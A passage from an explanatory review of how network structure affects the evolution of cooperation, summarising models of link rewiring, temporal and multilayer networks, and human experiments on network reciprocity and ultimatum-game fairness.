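| Two cooperators | Nobody | The link stays |
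| Cooperator and defector | The cooperator | The cooperator redirects the link with probability p, and otherwise it stays |
| Two defectors | Both | One of them redirects the link, more often the one with the higher payoff |

The probability p rises with the cooperator's payoff and falls with the defector's. It follows the same formula as Szabó and Tőke's copying rule, but with far more noise (K = 200).

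Suppose that cooperating gives a neighbour a benefit b = 2 at a cost c = 1, and that everyone has 30 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. A cooperator then earns 0 and a defector earns 30, but a cooperator that tries to drop its link to a defector still succeeds 46% of the time. It then links to a random neighbour of that defector, which requires no knowledge of the wider network. If the new neighbour cooperates, the switch raises the cooperator's payoff by 2 and lowers the defector's by 2.

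The outcome depends on W, the number of chances to redirect a link for each chance to change strategy. At W = 0 the network is fixed, and with 30 neighbours each the population behaves much like a well-mixed one, so defectors win. Above W ≈ 4, cooperators wiped out defectors even at b/c = 2, although the rule for fixed networks requires b/c > 30. The critical W was higher when individuals had more neighbours, since they had more links to redirect, and lower when payoffs had less influence on decisions.

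Redirecting links also makes degrees unequal, although everyone starts with the same number of neighbours. The largest hubs appeared when W was close to its critical value. If W is much lower, cooperators die out before they can attract many links. Near the critical value, a few cooperators survive and become hubs because everyone wants to link to them. These hubs help cooperation spread when payoffs are summed. If W is higher still, many cooperators survive and compete for the same links, so the hubs are smaller.

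In the model, leaving a neighbour carries no penalty and the new neighbour cannot refuse the link, so a defector can also leave another defector and attach itself to a cooperator. The cooperator's only protection is to leave in turn, which is one reason why speed matters so much.

### Partner choice in an experiment

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested how the speed of network change affects cooperation among 785 people. In each round, players could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. Some groups had a fixed network, and others had one that the experimenters reshuffled at random every round. In the remaining groups, some pairs could change their connection after each round. One player in each of these pairs learned what the other had just done, and could then cut their link or, if they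 had none, create one.

Cooperation declined on the fixed and reshuffled networks, and also when only 10% of pairs could change their connection in each round. It stayed high when 30% could, because players tended to cut links to defectors and form links with cooperators.

As in the simulations, slow rewiring was not enough. But unlike the simulated individuals, the players could foresee that they would lose neighbours if they defected, which gave them a motive to cooperate. They also chose partners based on past behaviour, so part of the effect is closer to reputation than to network reciprocity.

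### Networks that grow by payoff

Newcomers to a group also choose whom to link to, and they may prefer successful people. In *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2008), a network grows from three nodes to 1,000 while its members play a game with R = 1, S = P = 0 and temptation b. Ten newcomers arrive between rounds. Each cooperates or defects with equal probability and links to two existing nodes. A parameter ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they prefer nodes with high payoffs.

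When ε, the weight newcomers give to payoffs, is near 0, they link almost at random and no large hubs form. When ε is near 1, the network becomes scale-free, but only because some individuals cooperate. If everyone defected, every payoff would be zero, newcomers would have no reason to prefer one node to another, and hubs could not form. Cooperation is also highest when newcomers give payoffs the most weight, so hubs and cooperation support each other.

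The hubs were mostly defectors, and the cooperators had intermediate numbers of neighbours. A defecting hub earns b from each new cooperating neighbour, while a cooperating hub earns only 1, so the defecting hub attracts newcomers faster. Nodes with intermediate numbers of neighbours rarely receive new links, so cooperators there have time to form stable groups.

When the network stopped growing and the game continued, cooperation rose over a wide range of temptations because cooperators took over the hubs. When the temptation b was above 2.5, the few cooperators failed to take over the hubs and died out. Defecting hubs therefore result from growth, and the usual pattern of cooperating hubs returns once the network is fixed.

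### Links that come and go regardless of behaviour

Cooperators unsurprisingly benefit when individuals can avoid defectors, as Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) point out in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*. The effect is harder to predict when links change because of timetables, seasons or travel. One might expect such changes to break up clusters of cooperators.

In *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used records of face-to-face contacts at a conference, in a high school in two different years, and in an office. They divided each record into time windows and turned the contacts in each window into a network, called a snapshot. Individuals played g rounds on one snapshot before moving to the next, with summed payoffs and the copying rule from the hub simulations. For comparison, they combined all the contacts in each record into one static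 network.

Changing networks had more cooperators than static ones at almost every level of temptation, unless g, the number of rounds between network changes, was small. A likely reason is that each snapshot has far fewer links than the static network, which favours cooperation as long as clusters have time to form. Clusters don't have time to form if the network changes after every round or so.

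To compare networks, Li and colleagues measured how much the links change from one snapshot to the next. They divided the number of links that appear or disappear by the number present in at least one of the two snapshots. If both snapshots have ten links and share five, ten of 15 links change, giving 0.67. Cooperation did best at intermediate values. It also improved when they shuffled the contacts to remove bursts, which are short periods of high activity separated by long inactive ones.

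In these simulations, scale-free networks that changed over time supported more cooperation than random networks that did, as static scale-free networks do under strong selection. Under weak selection, static networks with hubs usually have a higher threshold for cooperation than regular ones, but this can reverse when the links change over time. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations with imitation updating on networks of 200 nodes with an average of six neighbours. The scale-free networks had a lower threshold than the regular ones when a random 30% of the links were active in each snapshot, but a higher one when 70% were active.

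Speed explains the advantage of sparse scale-free snapshots. A lone cooperator is less likely to take over a sparse scale-free snapshot than a regular one, but when it succeeds, it does so sooner, and so more often before the snapshot changes. In dense snapshots, the difference in speed is too small to compensate. The same pattern appeared in real contact data, where uneven networks did better than regular ones with time windows of 30 minutes to two hours, but worse with windows of six to twelve hours, which contain more contacts. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, also attributes the advantage of uneven networks to faster fixation.

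### Switching between two networks

Su and colleagues derived an exact condition for selection to favor cooperation in the donation game on networks that switch at random, under death-birth updating, summed payoffs and weak selection. In their main example, half of the population forms a star and the other half a clique, with one link between them. Now and then the two halves swap structures.

If the network never changes and has 17 or more nodes, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If it switches between two structures about as often as individuals update their strategies, cooperation in large populations is favoured when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) exceeds about 7. Switching can therefore allow cooperation to spread even though each network alone prevents it.

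Suppose both hubs and a few others cooperate at first. Cooperators then spread through the star faster than they disappear from the clique. Without a switch, they stop spreading, because the cooperator who connects the star to the clique faces many defectors. A switch turns the mostly cooperative star into a clique, where defectors spread only slowly, and turns the clique into a star, where cooperators can spread quickly. The switches must not be too rare, because in a population of 100 the threshold becomes negative if each network lasts more than about 240 updates per individual.

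The benefit depends on dense and sparse regions changing places. Su and colleagues also examined other patterns:

| Pattern of change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Four stars and four cliques swap, 1,200 nodes | Falls from 188 to 3.5 |
| Switching between two random or two scale-free networks without communities | Rises |
| The whole network alternates between dense and sparse | Up to about twice as high as with equal densities |
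| Periods of fast switching alternate with periods of slow switching | Typically up to 20% lower than with steady switching |

The bursts in the last row differ from those that Li, Zhou and colleagues found to harm cooperation, so the two results need not conflict. In the contact data, different individuals are active at different times, which makes it hard for a cluster to stay together. In the table, the whole network alternates between periods of rapid change and periods of no change, and clusters can form during the quiet periods.

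### The order of meetings

The order of meetings matters even if the set of meetings is fixed, as Meng, McAvoy and Li (2024) showed in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (published in *PNAS* in 2025). In their model, individuals play only with those they are meeting at the time, but can learn from anyone they ever meet. On a 20-node network grown by preferential attachment, the threshold was just under 20 when meetings followed the order in which the links formed, so that the hubs met first. Reversing the order lowered it markedly, and random orders gave values in between.

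Early meetings count most because a payoff difference between two individuals can favour one strategy over the other only while their strategies come from different sources, and the chance that they still do shrinks exponentially with time. Hubs should meet late because a cooperating hub may copy one of its many defecting neighbours, whereas individuals with few contacts can form a cooperative group first.

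Meng and colleagues turned this into a scheduling rule. They scored each snapshot by dividing its active members' share of all link ends by a measure of how closely the current meetings match the learning network, then placed snapshots with low scores first. This order lowered the threshold for office contacts and turned negative thresholds positive for hospital contacts. They suggest that an office could schedule meetings between teams this way. However, the sequence in the model starts when the first cooperator appears, and an office manager cannot know when that will be.

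### Groups that change

Meetings often involve more than two people. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics with temporal higher-order interactions*, simulated public goods games in changing groups, and also derived an approximate threshold for groups of equal size n:

r = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − 2q)δ)

Here δ is the share of groups that stay together from one period to the next, and q is below one half and falls as cooperators become more clustered. Each contribution gives every member, including the contributor, r times the amount contributed, so at r = 1 contributors get back exactly what they put in. If all groups are new in every period, δ is zero and the threshold is 1, so structure does not help cooperation. Some groups therefore have to last, though in the simulations a moderate duration gave most of the benefit.

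The formula also suggests that larger groups make cooperation easier, but this depends on how one measures the benefit. If r is the same for every member, a contribution to a larger group produces more in total. With δ = 0.5 and q = 0.25, the thresholds are:

| Group size | Needed value to each member, per unit of cost | Needed value to the whole group, per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
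| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

Cooperation gets easier in larger groups if everyone can use the whole good, as with a street light, but harder if the members have to divide it.

### Belonging to several networks

People have friends, relatives and colleagues, and may cooperate with some but not others. Theorists represent this with a multilayer network, where each layer holds one kind of relationship and the same people appear in every layer. *Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2020) reports that coupling between layers tends to promote cooperation, and can let it spread in all layers even if it would fail in each layer alone.

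The layers influence each other because people add up their payoffs from all of them. Someone who does well at work is therefore more likely to be copied by friends, whether or not they cooperate with those friends. For example, suppose a network has two layers, each a ring of ten people. Each ring has a threshold of about 2.67 on its own, but if b/c is 10 in one, the threshold in the other falls to 1.74.

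The second layer need not involve a dilemma. *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Bhaumik and Masuda, 2026) combines a donation game in one layer with two competing opinions in the other. The established opinion adds 1 to a person's payoff, and the new one adds r. The new opinion might be a fashion that makes people more attractive to imitate. In a two-layer ring of ten people, r = 2 lowers the threshold for cooperation slightly, from 2.67 to 2.57, and lowering it to 1.74 requires r = 10.8.

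The second layer helps cooperation if cooperators hold the favoured opinion more often than their rivals two steps away, and hurts it if the rivals hold it more often. Bhaumik and Masuda checked all 2.8 million distinct combinations of two-layer networks of six people and starting positions. Without the second layer, a large enough benefit could favour cooperation in only 17% of them. Among these, a new opinion with r above 1 lowered the benefit needed in 37% of cases and raised it in the other 63%, while one with r below 1 had the opposite effect. An opinion can therefore help cooperation on nearly any network that allows it, but whether r must be above or below 1 depends on the network and starting positions.

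They also computed thresholds for two real groups. Among 29 seventh-grade pupils, selection favours spite, with a threshold of −89.5. In a law firm of 71 people, the threshold is 52.4 without the second layer and lower if r exceeds 1. Changing r by 1 moves the pupils' threshold by 3.6, so only a strongly favoured opinion would change the outcome, but the theory assumes weak selection.

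## Experiments with people

In most of the models so far, individuals see what their neighbours earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Experiments can test whether people behave this way and whether the network helps cooperation. In a typical experiment, each participant keeps the same anonymous neighbours in every round and chooses one action that applies to all of them. Other participants play the same game but get new neighbours after every round. If the network helps cooperation, people with fixed neighbours should cooperate more.

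Early experiments found that network structure did little or nothing to promote cooperation. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) used square lattices, as did *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010). *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared networks that differed only in who was linked to whom. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) compared a lattice with a network in which some people had more neighbours than others.

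| | Players | Fixed network | Game | Rounds | Cooperation on the fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 400, in groups of 16 | 4 by 4 lattice | Prisoner's dilemma | 25 | No significant difference from reshuffled groups |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 13 by 13 lattice, eight neighbours | R = 7 cents, T = 10 cents, S = P = 0 | 47 and 58 | Fell from above 50% to about 20% |
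| Suri and Watts | 24 per network | Five networks, five neighbours each | Public goods game | 10 | Contributions fell in the same way on all five |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 in total | 25 by 25 lattice, or a network of unequal degrees | Prisoner's dilemma with S = P | Number not announced | Fell from about 60% to about 35% on both |

### Nowak and May's lattice with real players

Grujić and colleagues copied Nowak and May's set-up as closely as they could. They called the two actions "blue" and "yellow" to avoid suggesting what people ought to do, and after every round they showed players what each neighbour had done and earned. The same 169 people played on a fixed lattice, then with new neighbours in every round, then on another fixed lattice.

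With changing neighbours, cooperation stayed at about 20%. On the first fixed lattice it started above 50% and took about 25 rounds to settle. On the second it started at 32% and settled sooner. Fixed neighbours therefore made people more willing to try cooperating, but they did not keep it up. Cooperation probably started lower on the second lattice because everyone had already seen it fail.

Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, 15 with fixed neighbours and ten with changing ones. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found no significant difference between the two treatments in cooperation or in how players changed their strategies.

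These results contradict the original lattice model. Grujić and colleagues simulated players who copy their best neighbour, using the experiment's payoffs and lattice. Cooperation either died out or became nearly universal, depending on the starting positions, and never settled at 20%.

Other versions of the theory do not predict cooperation in these experiments. In the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, the temptation was 10/7 (1.43) times the reward. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations with eight neighbours and noisy copying, cooperators had already died out before the temptation reached 1.4. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, Allen and colleagues' condition for cooperation to be favoured is σR + S > T + σP. For 169 players with eight neighbours each, σ is 1.26, so the condition fails, with 8.8 on the left side and 10 on the right. On a 4 by 4 lattice where everyone has four neighbours,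 the benefit in a donation game would have to exceed seven times the cost for cooperation to be favoured. The lattice experiments are therefore evidence against deterministic copying of the best neighbour, but they hardly test the rule b/c > k.

### Triangles and unequal degrees

Suri and Watts recruited their players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. In each round, each player received ten points and could contribute any number of them. The experimenters multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and their five neighbours.

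The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was linked to everyone else, to a random network with almost no triangles. Players could not tell the networks apart because each player always saw five neighbours. If people who cooperate with cooperators reinforce one another, contributions should last longer in networks with many triangles. In 23 runs, Suri and Watts found no significant difference between the networks in any round. With only three to eight runs per network, they could have missed a small effect.

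An earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar (2007) reported differences between networks over 80 rounds. Suri and Watts point out that the differences were about as large in the first 20 rounds as later. Groups that happened to cooperate more at the start stayed ahead, so the networks may not have had any influence.

The evolutionary theory also predicts low contributions in a game like this one. If each contributed point returns m points to the contributor and to each of the five neighbours, the contributor loses 1 − m overall and each neighbour gains m. This is a donation game with b/c = 5m/(1 − m). On a connected regular network of 24 people with five neighbours each, the threshold for b/c is 7.9, so the theory favours contributing only if m is above 0.61. Public goods experiments commonly use an m of about 0.4.

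Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the prediction that had attracted the most attention, that unequal degrees promote cooperation. According to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*, the participants were final-year pupils from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of the pupils, 625 played on a lattice with four neighbours each, while the others played at the same time on a network with unequal degrees. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which fits a model to the data, reports that cooperation changed over time in much the same way on both networks. There was only one network of each kind, so the experiment cannot show how much cooperation varies between large groups. But the hub simulations predict a large difference in this type of game, and the experiment did not find one.

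### What people respond to

Grujić and colleagues tested whether people copy neighbours who earn more by checking how often a player's action matched that of their best-paid neighbour. The two matched more than 70% of the time. But because players had only two actions to choose from, many matches happen by chance. If most people defect, the best-paid neighbour is usually a defector, and so is the player. When Grujić and colleagues randomly rearranged the players on the lattice but kept each player's sequence of actions, they found about as many matches. In a questionnaire after the game, nobody reported copying their best-paid neighbour.

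Players who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and if anything slightly less likely. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation, because it depends on the player's own last action as well as their neighbours'.

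Not everyone behaved this way. Grujić and colleagues sorted the players into types, where "mostly" means more than two thirds of the time whatever the neighbours did:

| Type | First fixed lattice | Changing neighbours | Second fixed lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defect | 26 | 36 | 36 |
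| Always defect | 15 | 38 | 33 |

A simulation in which everyone followed the same average rule reproduced the final level of cooperation but made earnings too equal. A simulation with this mix of types came closer to the actual earnings. All types in it earned about the same on average, so players had no reason to switch types. In the model of Nowak and May, by contrast, strategies spread only through differences in earnings.

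Moody conditional cooperation may come from a simple habit of repeating actions that paid well enough. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes this explanation. Suppose that a player in the lattice experiment is satisfied with more than 28 cents per round, half of what eight cooperating pairs would pay:

| Cooperating neighbours | If the player cooperated | If the player defected |
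|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Earns 14, is dissatisfied and tends to defect | Earns 20, is dissatisfied and tends to cooperate |
| 6 of 8 | Earns 42, is satisfied and tends to cooperate again | Earns 60, is satisfied and tends to defect again |

Cooperating neighbours encourage a player to repeat their previous choice, whether that was to cooperate or defect. The player does not need to know anyone else's payoff or care what the neighbours did.

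Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their much larger experiment. People were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and they ignored their neighbours' payoffs.

There is some evidence for imitation, though. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, compared a lattice game in which players could see their neighbours' payoffs with one in which they could not. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly, but a closer analysis showed that players who could see the payoffs tended to copy more successful neighbours. People may therefore imitate success, but too weakly to change the overall level of cooperation.

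### Why conditional cooperation cancels the effect of the network

Conditional cooperators respond to their neighbours, but the network need not affect how much they cooperate. Suppose that everyone cooperates with a probability of 0.1 plus half the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. If 60% of players, placed at random, cooperate at first, the expected share of cooperating neighbours is 60% for a person with two neighbours and for a person with 50. Both therefore cooperate with probability 0.4 in the next round, and the probability then falls to 0.3, to 0.25 and eventually to 0.2. The expected course is the same on a lattice, a random network and a network with hubs.

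Players' actual behaviour is more complicated because it also depends on their own last action. But in the simulations of *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), which used the observed mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

Suri and Watts tested the explanation directly by letting a computer play four of the 24 positions without telling the other players. In some runs the four always contributed everything, and in others nothing. People contributed more when they had a generous neighbour and less when they had a selfish one. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions as well as raising them, so the average did not rise.

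When Suri and Watts placed generous players in adjacent pairs, people two links away contributed no more than in runs without them. People with two generous neighbours contributed less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free riding more attractive. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours on relatively fixed networks.

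Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked more generally which rules of behaviour make the network irrelevant. In their simulations, each player had a probability of cooperating, initially drawn at random, and revised it from time to time. They ran seven rules on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks of 1,000 players, as well as on two real communication networks and a well-mixed population. With R = 1, T = 1.5 and P = 0, they found:

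| Rule | Information about others | Does the network affect cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour who earns more, with a chance proportional to the difference | Payoffs | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison with occasional errors | Payoffs | Yes |
| Copy a neighbour or oneself in proportion to payoff | Payoffs | Yes |
| Copy the best-paid neighbour | Payoffs | Yes |
| Copy a random neighbour | Strategies only | No |
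| Move towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round | Actions only | No |
| Repeat actions that paid well enough | None | No |

The network affected cooperation under all the rules that compare neighbours' payoffs, and only under those. Of the last three rules, only repeating satisfactory actions produced a stable cooperation level of 30% to 40%, close to what Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues observed, and it did so if players' aspirations lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Copying a random neighbour keeps average cooperation at its starting level, whereas cooperation fell in the experiments. Moving towards the better-paying action leads to universal defection when S is negative.

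Cimini and Sánchez conclude that researchers should stop using payoff-based copying to model people, which goes further than the evidence allows. Their simulations show that other rules can explain an absence of network effects, but experiments with higher benefits have found them. Cimini and Sánchez accept that copying by payoff is appropriate in biology, where payoffs stand for offspring, so the experiments are not evidence against the theory for animals or microbes.

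### Cooperation that lasted on a fixed network

Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis provided the main positive evidence in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014). They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k). Cooperation remained high and stable when b/c exceeded k. It declined when b/c was equal to or lower than k, or when the experimenters reshuffled the players' positions.

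This helps explain the earlier failures, because those experiments offered cooperators too little benefit for the number of neighbours they had. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists low benefits among the possible reasons for the gap between theory and experiment, along with conditional cooperation, the initial positions of cooperators, and people learning from others that they can gain by free riding. Fixed neighbours did not sustain cooperation in a later experiment either. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%, but on fixed networks the rate fell to 42.8% by round 15.

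### Does repeated play explain it?

Individuals in the model behind b/c > k have no memory, but people on a fixed network remember what their neighbours did, so they can cooperate to receive cooperation later, which is direct reciprocity. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that local interaction matters in social and economic networks because it makes direct reciprocity possible.

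Direct reciprocity could produce the same threshold. Suppose that everyone cooperates and that each person's chance of cooperating in the next round equals the share of their neighbours who cooperated in this one. A player who defects for one round saves c on each of k neighbours, or ck. Each neighbour then sees one defector among k neighbours, and so becomes less likely to cooperate by 1/k. The player has k such neighbours and therefore expects to lose b in the next round. If only these two rounds count, defecting does not pay when

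b > ck, or b/c > k

With b = 6 and c = 1, a player with two neighbours saves 2 by defecting and loses 6, while a player with eight neighbours saves 8 and still loses only 6. This calculation does not involve imitation, clustering or evolution. The number of neighbours matters because each neighbour gives only partial attention to any one person.

The threshold would be lower if players also considered later rounds, and higher if neighbours responded less strongly. The same calculation predicts the decline that Grujić and colleagues observed. A defector among eight cooperators gained 3 cents from each, or 24 cents, while the expected loss in the next round would have been only 7 cents even if neighbours had responded as strongly as in the example.

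Results that agree with b/c > k therefore don't show which mechanism is responsible. Reshuffling neighbours doesn't show this either, because it breaks up clusters of cooperators and ends repeated contact at the same time. Grujić and colleagues found one sign of direct reciprocity. They report that players with changing neighbours no longer responded to them as they did on a fixed lattice, and conclude that conditional cooperation on the fixed lattice was an attempt to be reciprocal.

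The networks that Suri and Watts used could help to separate the two explanations if contributions returned more. Suppose each point contributed returned 0.7 to each of the six people, making b/c about 11.7. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, this would favour cooperation on a connected network of 24 people but not in separate groups of six, where everyone's rivals are also their neighbours. Direct reciprocity should work at least as well in the separate groups, because everyone who sees a defection can respond to it and outsiders influence nobody. If cooperation lasted in the separate groups, direct reciprocity would be the better explanation.

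People also cooperate more when they can leave bad partners, but these experiments also involve reputation. On fixed networks, the evidence suggests that cooperation depends on the number of neighbours and the benefit of cooperating, but it remains doubtful that people copy successful neighbours.

### Demanding responders at the hubs

Most experiments on uneven networks assign people to positions at random. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, instead chose who occupied the hubs. They recruited 384 undergraduates to play the ultimatum game in groups of 48, with 24 proposers and 24 responders in fixed roles. Each round, a proposer made the same offer, out of 100, to all partners, and each responder set one lowest acceptable offer. A player's score was the average over all partners.

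For the first 30 rounds, players had four partners who changed every round. Han and colleagues then identified the six responders in each group who had demanded the most, and called them leaders. For another 30 rounds, everyone played on a fixed network, either regular or uneven, that linked proposers only to responders. On the regular network, everyone had four partners. On the uneven network, each proposer still had four, but six responders had seven and 18 had three.

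Han and colleagues placed the leaders at random on the regular network, on the periphery of the uneven one, or at its hubs. In an additional treatment, they used fixed networks in both halves of the experiment, first the regular one and then the uneven one with leaders at the hubs. The results are averages over the last ten rounds:

| Network and position of the leaders | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable offer |
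|---|---|---|
| Regular, random positions | Lowest of the three main conditions | Lowest of the three main conditions |
| Uneven, periphery | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Uneven, hubs | 47.9 | Highest of the three main conditions |
| Additional treatment, regular network | 46.9 | 35.9 |
| Additional treatment, uneven network with leaders at hubs | 49.5 | 41.5 |

Leaders at the hubs brought offers close to an even split without causing more rejections. In the additional treatment, groups rejected fewer offers, which raised the average total that a proposer and a responder received from 91.6 to 94.8 out of 100.

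### How a few responders raised everyone's offers

Han and colleagues found that more than 90% of offers on the fixed networks were close to what would have earned the proposer the most, given what their partners had demanded in the previous round. In the first half of the experiment, leaders demanded about 40 and other responders about 20, so a proposer had to choose between offering 20, which leaders would reject, and offering 40, which everyone would accept.

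An offer of 40 earns the proposer 60 from every partner. An offer of 20 earns 80, but only from partners who are not leaders. The larger offer is therefore better if more than a quarter of the proposer's partners are leaders:

| Position of the leaders | Average share of leaders among a proposer's partners | Proposer's average payoff from offering 20 | Proposer's average payoff from offering 40 |
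|---|---|---|---|
| Periphery | 3/16 | 65 | 60 |
| Random, on the regular network | 4/16 | 60 | 60 |
| Hubs | 7/16 | 45 | 60 |

Six leaders with seven links each account for 42 of the network's 96 links, so their demands affect almost half of all deals. Once proposers raise their offers to satisfy the leaders, the other responders can demand more without losing money, and they did so in the experiment. They had demanded less while partners were changing, when a refusal cost them money and had little effect on later offers.

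Fixed partners also made it profitable to be demanding. Leaders earned less than other responders in the first half of the experiment, when partners changed, but more on the fixed networks. A leader's refusals encouraged higher offers, which benefited other players when partners changed and also reached the leader when partners were fixed.

This process differs from the hub effects in evolutionary simulations. In the simulations of Sinatra and colleagues, a hub earns a large total payoff, and its neighbours copy its strategy. In the experiment, payoffs were averages, so having more partners did not in itself make anyone richer. Proposers could not copy the responders they were linked to, because the two had different roles. Instead, they adjusted to the responders' demands, and a hub had more influence because more proposers had to deal with it.

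Hubs can also reduce fairness through this process if undemanding people occupy them. Han and colleagues simulated scale-free networks in which proposers always chose the best response and responders' demands were drawn from the results of many earlier ultimatum games. On networks of 1,000 people with about four partners each, the average offer was 43.5 when the most demanding responders had the most links, 40.9 when positions were random, and 34.0 when the most demanding had the fewest links. On much larger networks with about 126 partners per responder, the first two averages were almost equal, at 49.9 and 49.6, but the third was only 42.3. Proposers with many partners nearly always face enough demanding responders if positions are random, but not if the most demanding responders have the fewest links.

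The experiment provides limited evidence for an effect of unequal connectivity. Each treatment had only two groups, and people within a group influence one another, so there are few independent observations. The average offer on the regular network in the additional treatment was 46.9, only one point below the 47.9 for leaders at hubs. The later increase to 49.5 could partly reflect experience, because the same people had already played 30 rounds.

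The condition with leaders on the periphery also does not fit the explanation neatly. The best-response calculation and the simulations both predict lower offers there than on the regular network, but offers in the experiment were higher. One possible reason is that Han and colleagues placed the peripheral leaders close together, so some proposers may have faced several leaders at once. The average share of leaders does not capture this.
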